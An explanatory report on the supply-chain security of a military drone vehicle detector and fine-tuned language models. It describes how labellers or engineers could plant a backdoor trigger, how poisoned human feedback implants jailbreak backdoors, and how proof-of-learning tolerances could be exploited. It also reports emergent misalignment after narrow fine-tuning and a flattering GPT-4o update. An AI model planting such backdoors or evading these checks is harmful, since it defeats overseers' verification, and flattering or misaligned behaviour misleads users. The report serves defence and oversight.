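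None of these reports describes stolen defence data or altered labels. But someone who had altered labels would have kept quiet, unlike Lapsus$, which claimed its theft publicly.

### Hidden test items

Labelling companies commonly mix in items whose answers they already know, without telling the labellers which ones. Suppose 12 people each label 1,000 of the April frames, and each person's work includes 100 test frames. If honest labellers get 5% of frames wrong, in line with the 95% accuracy Enabled Intelligence says it maintains, each would make about five mistakes on the test frames.

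If one labeller falsified 200 frames to plant the tarpaulin backdoor, they would make about 24 mistakes and stand out immediately. Five labellers who falsified 40 frames each would average only about nine. Investigating everyone with nine or more mistakes would flag each of the five about half the time and at least one of them more than 97% of the time, but it would also flag 6% of the honest labellers.

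Those results depend on trucks under orange tarpaulins appearing as often in the test frames as in the rest of the footage. The program should therefore draw new test frames from each month's footage and have its own staff label them, because a contractor that writes its own test can leak the answers, and labellers learn to recognise repeated frames.

### Agreement between labellers

Another check is to give the same frames to two people and compare their answers. The raw agreement rate can mislead, because two people who nearly always answer "no truck" will agree most of the time without looking carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

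κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people review 1,000 frames. When both are honest, each reports a truck in 100 frames, and they disagree about 40 frames. Ten of the trucks they both report are under orange tarpaulins.

| Labellers | Agreement | Kappa |
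|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 96% | 0.78 |
| One leaves out the ten tarpaulin trucks | 95% | 0.71 |
| Both leave them out | 96% | 0.76 |

Two colluding labellers score better than one attacker working alone, and even the lone attacker's score is probably within the range of an ordinary bad month. Examining the disagreements is more useful, because a reviewer who opened the 50 disputed frames in the second case would find a truck under an orange tarpaulin in ten of them.

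### Repeated labelling and collusion

The program can also have three people label every frame and keep the majority answer. If each answer has an independent probability p of being corrupt, and corrupt labellers give the same false answer, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are corrupt:

P(wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.05, this is 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 0.7%. If the April footage shows tarpaulin trucks in 400 frames, a single labeller per frame would leave about 20 false labels and a majority vote about three. The other 397 frames would teach the detector to report those trucks, so the backdoor would probably fail. (Random assignment matters here, because a labeller who can choose frames can collect the ones with tarpaulins.)

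Now suppose all three people work for one vendor, where a supervisor can overwrite their answers. If there is a 5% chance that the supervisor is corrupt, the chance of a wrong majority on any frame is back to 5%. The average number of false labels is also the same as with single labelling, 20 out of 400, but they are no longer scattered. There is a 95% chance that none are false and a 5% chance that all 400 are, with no correct labels to counteract them.

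Adding a second vendor doesn't help if the first still supplies two of the three votes. The program would need three separate vendors, or a rule that sends every disagreement to its own staff. Under that rule, a false label is accepted only if all three answers are corrupt, which for independent labellers has a chance of 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. However, staff would have many frames to review. If honest labellers make independent mistakes on 5% of frames, at least one of the three will be wrong on 14%, or about 1,700 of the 12,000 April frames.

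Vendors also have to be separate in practice. Two companies that send their overflow to the same subcontractor may supply the same person's judgment twice, possibly without knowing it. A program needs the subcontractors' names before it can count the vendors' labels as separate votes.

### Telling sabotage from ordinary mistakes

Labels made in good faith contain enough errors to hide an attack. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong on average. For the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the figure was at least 6%. Researchers rely on these test sets to measure accuracy.

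A contract that accepts 95% accuracy allows 600 wrong frames in the April set, so 200 poisoned frames would fall well within that limit. A stricter limit is hard to enforce because honest labellers disagree about many frames of drone footage.

The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. A tired labeller misses trucks of every kind and sometimes draws boxes around sheds, whereas the tarpaulin errors are all missed trucks that share a visible feature. If labellers normally miss 5% of trucks, they should miss about ten of 200 under tarpaulins, so 200 misses would be very hard to explain as carelessness. Reviewers would see this only if they grouped the errors by tarpaulin, and they have no reason to choose that feature before the attack is discovered. They can group errors by labeller, supervisor and subcontractor without guessing which feature the attacker used.

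### Poisoned feedback for language models

Contractors also supply judgements about text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This matters for military programs that fine-tune text models, a service Scale's agreement also covers.

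In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then marks the harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a model that refuses such requests except from people who know the word. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Getting the backdoor into the language model itself required poisoning about 5% of the data, in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

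The second stage of training seems to provide some protection, but newer methods remove it. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) reports that an attacker who chose carefully which comparisons to corrupt could succeed against this method with as little as 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for the older method.

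If 100 people contribute equally to a feedback dataset, poisoning 5% of it takes five people who falsify everything they submit, while one person who falsifies half of their answers can poison 0.5%. Giving the same comparison to several people helps less here than it does with drone frames, because honest people often prefer different answers, and a program that discarded every disputed comparison would lose many of its most informative ones. The program can at least have a second person from a different company review every comparison in which someone preferred the harmful answer.

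## Can a developer prove which data and code produced a set of weights?

A developer can prove this only in part. The developer can sign a record of the training run, but anyone who relies on it has to trust the people who ran the training system. A buyer with enough computing power can check further by repeating the training. A mathematical proof would remove most of the need for trust, but producing one still takes at least ten thousand times as much computing as the training.

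### Two valid signatures with nothing between them

Suppose the drone program hires an outside developer for April's retraining. It sends the developer a signed dataset of 12,000 frames and gets back signed weights, with an AI BOM that lists the dataset's root hash. Both signatures are valid, but one of the developer's engineers trained the detector on an altered copy of the dataset in which 200 trucks under orange tarpaulins had no bounding boxes.

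The first signature proves that the program approved the original frames, and the second proves that the developer released those weights. Neither proves that the developer trained the weights on those frames.

### What the controls ask of the developer

| Control | What it requires | For April's training run |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4(4) | Validate the composition and provenance of critical components | Check the developer's account of the run |
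| SA-10 | The developer controls changes to listed items and makes only approved ones | List the frames, labels, base weights, checkpoints and settings |
| SA-10(5) | The developer protects the link between the build data for the current version and its master copy | Protect the record that ties the weights to their dataset |
| SA-15 | The developer follows a documented process and records its tools and their settings | Record the software versions, random seed, learning rate and type of GPU |
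| SA-15(11) | The developer archives the component with the evidence from its final review | Keep what a rerun would need |
| SA-8(29) | Use procedures that let someone reconstruct the component exactly | Make the training job repeatable |

SR-4(4) comes closest to requiring proof, because it requires the organization to validate the provenance record kept under SR-4. NIST calls this establishing the "pedigree". However, the organization chooses the method. If the program compared the delivered files with the hashes in the AI BOM, the engineer's weights would pass. It could instead require a rerun of the training, or a signed record from a training service that the engineer can't alter.

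SA-10 also leaves a blank for the items the developer must control. NIST's examples include source code, design documents and test fixtures, but not datasets or weights. SA-10(4) requires tools that compare new versions of code with old ones. Comparison works when a programmer changes a few lines, but retraining can change nearly every weight, so comparing the old and new files reveals little. SA-10(6) requires updates to match the developer's master copy, but in this case that copy already contains the backdoor, so a backdoored update would pass the check.

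NIST's moderate and high baselines include SA-10 and SA-15, but no baseline includes SR-4(4). In August 2025, NIST added an enhancement to SA-15 on log formats, but it doesn't help a developer prove where a set of weights came from either.

### Signed training records

In-toto is an open format for signed statements about the steps in a software supply chain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses such statements to describe how a build service turned source code into a program, and grades how well the service protects them. A training job also turns inputs into an output file, so the same method can work for April's detector:

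1. A training service starts the job on a clean machine with no internet access.
2. The service hashes the code, settings, base weights and dataset.
3. The job trains the detector, and the service hashes the new weights.
4. The service puts all the hashes in one statement and signs it with a key that the job can't reach.
5. The ground station checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

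This signed statement is an attestation. If the engineer gave the service the altered dataset, its root hash would not match the approved one. Cutting off internet access prevents the job from downloading extra frames while it runs, which the record would omit. CoSAI also recommends recording where each data source came from and how the developer processed it.

Hashing is fast, even for large models. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing a language model with eight billion weights, along with the values its training software keeps between steps, takes around 15 seconds on an Apple computer. But the program has to trust whoever runs the training service. An administrator could sign a false statement, and so could an intruder who took over the service, much as the SolarWinds attackers took over a build process.

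### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors and recent data-centre GPUs support confidential computing, which encrypts a job's memory so that the machine's administrator can't read or alter it. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program checks that the hash matches the training software it approved, and only then sends the key that decrypts the footage. The approved software hashes the dataset, trains the detector, and signs the record of inputs and outputs with a key that never leaves the protected environment.

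The program then has to trust the chip manufacturer, the approved software and the physical security of the server room, instead of the developer's administrators. Physical security matters because someone with access to the chip may be able to attack it. The processor's signature covers the software but not the footage, so if a flaw let an engineer load extra frames, the record would be false but its signature would still be valid.

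Encryption slows training, but nobody has to train the model twice. The method doesn't limit the model's size, although every processor and GPU used in training, and the links between them, need protection. Protecting all of this is easier for a detector trained on one server than for a language model trained on thousands of GPUs.

### Why two honest runs give different weights

A program can avoid relying on the developer's records by repeating the training and comparing the resulting weights. But two runs with the same data and code often produce different weights, because computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs.

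*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order of adding 16-bit numbers changes the total. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it gets −65,503, which the format can't store, so it rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

A GPU splits long sums among many units that work in parallel, and different GPUs combine the partial sums differently. In another example from Badash and colleagues, the same short calculation gives 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Such differences can accumulate over thousands of training steps. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) also lists drivers and software libraries as causes, and concludes that exact recomputation can't be used as a check.

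That conclusion now looks too pessimistic. Arun and colleagues built a software library that performs additions in the same order on all hardware. It slowed the training of a one-billion-weight language model by about 60%. The library covers the operations used in two families of language model, so an object detector might require adding others.

Badash and colleagues imitate the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, without changing the developer's GPU software. Their results matched the GPU's bit for bit on large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, across three NVIDIA chip designs. Ordinary processors are far slower at this work, so the method suits spot checks better than full reruns.

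### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows for slight differences between reruns. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer hands over a series of checkpoints, each with a list of the records used to reach it and the internal state of the training software. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the records listed for the next, and rejects the proof if the result is too far from the developer's next checkpoint. Checking every segment would repeat the whole run, so the verifier usually checks a few.

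Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a formula for "too far". If V is the starting checkpoint, W is the developer's next one and Ŵ is the verifier's result, then

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The verifier accepts the segment if the error stays below a tolerance ε. Suppose training moves the weights a distance of 10 and honest reruns land about 0.3 apart, an error of 3%. The verifier might set ε at 5% to avoid rejecting honest work. A dishonest developer can then move the weights about 0.5 away from the verifier's result, in any direction, and still pass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests can't detect small changes to the weights, which an attacker could use to insert a backdoor.

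Other attacks falsify the history itself. The table shows how Choi and colleagues respond to them.

| Attack | What the developer does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen start | Claims a "random" start that is already close to the final weights | Derive the starting weights from a hash of the dataset |
| Designed data | Makes or reorders records to push the weights toward a chosen result | Derive the order of the records from the same hash |
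| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, which used undisclosed data | Look for a sudden jump in the weights |
| Interpolation | Fills the jump with invented checkpoints | Test each checkpoint on the data it supposedly just learned |
| Added data | Trains on undeclared records as well | Rerun segments where the weights moved unusually far |
| Omitted data | Claims records that it never used | Test checkpoints on a sample of the claimed records |

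If the training order is derived from a hash of the dataset, changing one record reshuffles all of them. The developer then can't design a record to push the weights in a known direction, because they can't know what the weights will be when training reaches that record. This also works for monthly batches, with a new order for each. However, the vehicle detector starts from downloaded weights, which the hash can't determine.

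The tests on checkpoints rely on overfitting. A model usually does slightly better on records it has trained on than on records the developer held back, and the gap is largest at the first checkpoint after it trains on them. A verifier who samples 1% of the records can run the tests with about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The main experiments used a language model with 124 million weights, and the researchers also examined published checkpoints of models with up to one billion.

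These tests probably wouldn't catch the engineer. Replacing 200 of 12,000 frames changes 1.7% of the dataset, and the smallest omission in the experiments was 5%. Replacing frames also keeps the number of records the same, which can hide the unusual movement in the weights that would prompt a rerun. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, and that it may need changes for image models, which often train on the same data many times.

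Training on 12,000 frames is a fairly small job, so the drone program could repeat all of it. It could then install the weights it trained on the approved data, without having to decide whether the developer's weights differ for an innocent reason.

### Hiring two trainers and a referee

A client that can't afford to rerun the training itself can pay two or more developers to do the same job. In Arun and colleagues' system, the developers use arithmetic that gives identical results on all hardware, and the system accepts the weights if the final hashes match. If they don't, a referee compares the hashes of the developers' checkpoints to find where the runs first differ. The developers repeat that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until they narrow the disagreement to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only that operation and rejects the developer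 who got it wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, settling a dispute means repeating less than 6% of the training. Two developers, each taking 60% longer, would together cost about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run. The client gets the right weights if at least one developer is honest, but if both return the same false weights, there is no dispute and the client accepts them. As with labelling vendors, the program should therefore check that the two don't share a subcontractor. Most of the researchers work for Gensyn, a company with a commercial interest in outsourced training.

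### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, which fix their contents without disclosing them, much as a hash does. It then translates every training step into equations and produces a proof that the agreed code turned the committed data into the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training, and they need to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it, not the developer's staff, hardware or competitors. This would suit the publisher of the detector's base model, which has never disclosed its training data.

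According to Arun and colleagues, producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 proof system, needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Arun and colleagues give the same time for a network with 125 million weights. In batches of 32, one pass over the April frames takes 375 steps, so proving that pass at Kaizen's speed would take nearly four days. Ten passes would take 39 days, so the next monthly retraining would be due before the proof was ready.

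Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step for large language models with current techniques. Despite its name, their system proves a test result. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test data, and the developer proves how the committed weights perform on it. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, the proof takes 131 seconds. This procedure stops a developer from tailoring the weights to the test or inventing a score, but it doesn't show which data produced the weights. A developer could validly prove that a backdoored detector scores high on pictures without the trigger.

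### What a perfect proof would leave open

Suppose the developer could provide a perfect proof that the dataset with root hash 6b0f…, the base weights with hash a35e… and version 7d49… of the training code produced April's weights. The engineer's altered dataset would no longer work, because its root hash would differ. The proof would also rule out undeclared frames and edits to the weights after training.

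If the contractor's labeller had falsified the tarpaulin labels before the program signed the dataset, the proof would still be valid, and it would establish that the poisoned dataset produced the backdoored weights. It would not show what data the publisher had used to train the base weights, or whether the training code was safe. CoSAI warns that someone who alters a model's source code could build a backdoor into its architecture, and a proof would only confirm that the developer had run that code. The program would still have to review the labels and the code. However, an investigator could limit the search for a backdoor's source to the dataset, base weights and code identified in the proof.

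## When does retraining or fine-tuning require a new security review?

Every retraining needs some review because it produces new weights, but most retraining doesn't require a new authorization. DoD leaves the decision to reauthorize to the authorizing official and says a system should be reauthorized if its risk posture changes. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Experiments on language models have shown that a few thousand narrow training examples can alter answers on unrelated subjects.

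### May's update, step by step

Suppose April's vehicle detector is in service and the program wants to replace it with May's. The controls set out this sequence:

| Control | What it requires | For May's update |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | Record the approved configuration | List April's weights, dataset, base weights, training code, settings and alert threshold |
| CM-3 | Review and approve the change | State which frames are new, who labelled them and what else changed |
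| CM-4 | Analyse the effects before making the change | Compare May's detector with April's |
| CM-4(1) | Do the analysis in a separate test environment | Run both on a machine that can't send alerts to the analysts |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | Let only the release manager install weights |
| CA-7 | Monitor the system continuously | Track alerts, missed vehicles and the state of the controls |
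| CA-6 | Keep the authorization current | Give the authorizing official the evidence and ask whether the approval still holds |

NIST's moderate baseline includes all of these except CM-4(1), so a civilian agency could analyze the change without a separate test environment. DoD suggests all five CM entries for models in development, but its list for deployed models omits CM-3, CM-4 and CM-4(1). The program should therefore treat each monthly retraining as development, even though a detector is already in service.

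In its draft guidance for CM-4, NIST warns that "Minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", and the alert threshold is an example. Suppose the detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score and reports those above 0.5. On a test set with 500 trucks, it reports 460. If 40 of those 460 score between 0.5 and 0.6, raising the threshold to 0.6 doubles the number of missed trucks from 40 to 80, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

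Overall scores can also hide the effects of retraining. Suppose April's detector finds 9,200 of 10,000 test vehicles and May's retrained version finds 9,230. The new version may have gained 90 vehicles and lost 60 that April's found. A reviewer should look at those 60. If 40 of them are trucks under orange tarpaulins, the reviewer has good reason to stop the release. This check can reveal the problem only if the test set contains such trucks, so a clean comparison doesn't rule out a backdoor.

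NIST's draft suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and limiting its account to specific datasets. For example, the detector's training job could be allowed to read the approved frames but not to install weights at the ground station. DoD also suggests CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve specified changes, so that one engineer can't train a detector and install it alone.

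After release, analysts should count alerts and also check a random sample of frames in which the detector reported nothing, because a missed truck doesn't produce an alert.

### Which changes go back to the authorizing official

According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new system authorization. The team still has to assess the model and scan for vulnerabilities each time, and the authorizing official has the final say. DoD also tells organizations to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into operation. The program could use that occasion to agree on rules such as these:

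| Change | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| New frames from the approved contractor, with the same base weights, code and settings | Run the standard data checks and tests, then add the results to the authorization package |
| New training settings or alert threshold | Add a specific impact analysis |
| New contractor, subcontractor or labelling software | Review the supplier before training |
| New base weights | Assess the model and its provenance again |
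| Detection of people as well as vehicles | Review the impact rating and ask for a new decision |
| Alerts that go directly to a weapon instead of an analyst | Require a new authorization |

These rules are illustrative, since DoD doesn't prescribe a list. The first rule would cover the tarpaulin labels, because they would arrive in an ordinary batch from an approved contractor. Routine updates therefore still need data checks.

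### How far a narrow change can spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on coding requests with insecure answers. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the dataset as 6,000 requests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

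Later results vary widely. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the original recipe on a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with the 4.7% first reported for that model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after narrow training on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised the rate above 40% in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. However, some of the paper's test questions concerned safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found rates well under 1%.

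Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two were consistently more misaligned than the secure-code copies, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were more misaligned with one random seed but not with another. Because the same data and settings can give different results, the weights still have to be tested even when the training procedure has been approved.

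The length of training mattered too. In one 40-step run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight steps with no significant misalignment, but it was clearly misaligned by the end. Increasing the number of steps from eight to 40 might look minor in a change request. Stopping early doesn't always prevent misalignment, though. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned only about 39% of the task on average.

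Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% is therefore a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ordinary ability, so part of its shift may reflect general damage. The shift didn't clearly depend on model size, which ranged up to 70 billion weights.

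Their results also show that an impact analysis can miss a change if it relies on a short test. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is, because seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected the results. Reviewers therefore have good reason not to expect it after every fine-tuning, but they also can't reliably predict the outcome from a description of the dataset.

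Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on small amounts of data, some of it benign, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. An agency that fine-tunes a text model on its own maintenance manuals should therefore repeat the refusal tests, even if nobody has tampered with the manuals.

None of these experiments used an object detector, so they are only weak evidence about the drone program. A simpler reason to test the detector broadly is that training it on a month of desert footage might make it worse at finding trucks in snow.

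### Routes that allow frequent change

Agencies and regulators can approve a process for making changes in several ways, so that not every change needs a separate decision. One is DoD's continuous ATO. According to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Risk Management* page, the evaluation criteria for a continuous ATO apply to a "software factory", meaning the team and automated pipeline that build the software. The monthly retraining job resembles such a pipeline, but DoD's July 2025 guide set no criteria for AI systems.

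The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct also emphasises automation and continuous monitoring, but its outline is too general to show whether a retrained detector needs a new decision.

FedRAMP introduced rules in 2025 that sort changes to cloud services by type. Providers can make routine recurring changes without special notice. They report "adaptive" changes afterwards and announce "transformative" ones in advance. A provider could reasonably classify monthly retraining as routine, so a customer that wants to test each new model should require notice in its contract.

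The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the most useful precedent. Since December 2022, US law has let it approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

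A plan for the detector could allow up to 3,000 new frames a month from the approved contractor, with fixed base weights and training settings. It could require the program to stop the release if the detector finds fewer trucks than an agreed minimum. Anything outside those limits would go back to the authorizing official. Medical plans mainly address the risks of changes made in good faith. A military program also has to expect an attacker who knows the limits and stays within them, so it should keep its test frames secret from the people who supply the training data.

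### Stale models and regular openings for an attacker

Fully reviewing every update would leave the analysts with outdated detectors. If each review took three months, a detector updated in May would reach them in August, when the vegetation and perhaps the adversary's vehicles looked different. The reviews would also delay updates that removed known poison.

Pre-approving monthly retraining gives an attacker regular chances to insert poisoned data. If each monthly attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing the checks, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Retraining once a year would give reviewers more time before the data reached a deployed detector, but it wouldn't remove this risk, because the same 12 months of footage would still enter the dataset.

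Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the plan allows each monthly update to lower the share of trucks detected by up to one percentage point. Twelve updates could then lower it from 92% to 80%. The program should therefore compare each detector with both the previous one and the one from the last full review. It should compare the training data in the same way, since an attacker could add 20 poisoned frames a month for ten months instead of 200 at once.

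Frequent updates are the better choice for the detector if the program checks each batch of data and periodically reviews the whole dataset. If it can't do both, it should retrain less often.

### Models that learn in operation

A model that learns while in use has no stable version to approve. DoD lists continued training after deployment as a threat to operational systems, and says that how attackers can reach a model depends partly on when the organization stops its learning.

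The program can let a separate copy of the detector learn from new footage while the working detector stays fixed. It periodically freezes the copy, tests it and submits it as a change under CM-3. Analysts keep using the current version until the new one is approved. If the mission requires learning in the field, the authorizing official has to approve the learning process and its limits, because the weights can change before anyone reviews them.

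### Hosted models that a vendor changes

When an agency uses a model on a vendor's servers, it usually can't hash the weights or tell when the vendor has replaced them. The vendor can also change the model's instructions or filters. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it excessively flattering, then withdrew the update within days. If an agency had tested the model earlier that month, its results would not have covered the version its staff were using after the update.

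Some vendors offer dated model versions, such as the one labelled 2024-08-06 that Schreiber and Goldstein used. An agency should request a fixed version where possible and require notice before the vendor changes or retires it. It can also send the same private test questions every day and investigate any sudden change in the answers. If 2% of answers normally fail, a set of 1,000 should produce about 20 failures, and 40 would be very unlikely by chance. These tests can detect broad changes but may miss a narrow one, so the contract still has to require notice.

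### What rollback needs

CM-2(3) requires an organization to keep previous configurations so that it can return to them, but lets it choose how many. That number should reflect how long poisoning might go unnoticed. Suppose the tarpaulin labels entered the dataset in April and the program discovers them while July's detector is in service. If the program has kept only the three previous versions, from April, May and June, all of them may contain the backdoor, and it needs the March version.

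Besides the old weights, the program needs March's configuration files, alert threshold and compatible software. DoD recommends containers for this purpose. The program must also correct or remove the false labels, or August's retraining will recreate the backdoor.

Two controls on DoD's lists appear to conflict. SI-2(6) requires removing old software versions after an update, while CM-2(3) requires keeping previous versions to support rollback. The program can satisfy both by deleting old detectors from the ground station and keeping signed copies in protected storage. Two people should approve any rollback, because an intruder could otherwise use it to reinstall a backdoored version.

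Further training is a riskier way to repair a poisoned model than returning to a version from before the poisoning, because it can be unclear whether the training removed the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed emergent misalignment with 200 benign examples, but in *An Emergent Mirage*, a similarly quick recovery was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies only hid the bad behaviour until a particular context brought it back.

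The program should practise a rollback before it needs one, because the container from March may not run on a server whose graphics drivers have been updated since then.

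## What can the government exclude by origin, and does origin predict a compromised model?

The government can exclude a supplier or its products without first showing that anyone tampered with the products. A model's origin indicates who could pressure its developer, but it is weak evidence that the weights contain a backdoor. The best-known tests of Chinese models found political bias and poor resistance to attack, not a planted backdoor. The supplier that DoD excluded most publicly in 2026 was American, and the dispute was about terms of use.

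### SR-5 and the exclusion laws

SR-5 requires an organization to use acquisition strategies, contract terms and purchasing methods that reduce supply chain risk. All three NIST baselines include it and leave the organization to specify the methods. The drone program could specify "no base weights from developers under a foreign adversary's control" or "no base weights without disclosed training data". It can tailor rules like these, but the exclusion laws apply regardless of its security plan.

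| Legal tool | Who decides | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Secretary of Homeland Security, Secretary of Defense or Director of National Intelligence | A source or product, from the contracts and systems that the order covers |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the same act | Head of an executive agency | A source, from that agency's purchases of covered technology |
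| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | A source, from purchases for national security systems |
| Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act | Congress, by naming developers | DeepSeek's AI, from DoD systems |

A FASCSA order starts with a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, the three officials review the recommendation and anything the supplier has submitted, then decide whether to issue an order. An exclusion order stops new purchases, while a removal order requires agencies to remove a product from systems they already run.

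The contract clause that carries these orders has applied to new solicitations since 4 December 2023, according to the Federal Register (2023). The first order came in September 2025. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, at least every three months. If they find a new order, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied or used the banned product. The General Services Administration (GSA) says contractors must pass the clause to subcontractors at every tier. Checking SAM.gov isn't always enough, because some orders appear only in the solicitation, according to SamSearch's *4.2303 FASCSA orders*.

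If an order banned a model, a labelling subcontractor that used it to draw boxes around vehicles would have to report that use, but could do so only if it knew which model its labelling software was built on.

DoD's own power to exclude sources comes from section 3252, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Without naming any country, it defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a source, the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The Secretary must also send Congress a notice that discusses those measures.

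The Secretary can then drop the source from a competition or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor. If the Secretary also decides to keep the reasons secret, the excluded company can't challenge the action in a bid protest. An excluded model publisher might therefore never learn whether DoD had found a problem in its weights.

Section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, normally requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, but an agency head can act faster to address an urgent national security interest.

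Section 1532 is the most direct of the four because it names DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. It directs DoD to keep their AI off DoD systems and remove any already there, but allows waivers. It also deals with AI from other companies linked to China and certain other countries, so a program considering another Chinese developer's weights should have a lawyer check the definitions.

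The Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and bureaus of the Commerce Department later barred it from government devices. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council to list AI from foreign adversaries and would bar agencies from buying it, with exceptions.

Bans on DeepSeek's app also address a privacy risk, because the app sends whatever users type to the company's servers in China. Downloaded weights on an isolated ground station don't pose that risk, so the remaining concern is what the model learned.

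### The designation of Anthropic

In autumn 2025, DoD asked Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, to remove all its restrictions on military use. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that DoD would designate the company a supply chain risk.

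Two letters dated 3 March formalized the designation, one under section 3252 and the other under section 4713 (Mondaq, *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

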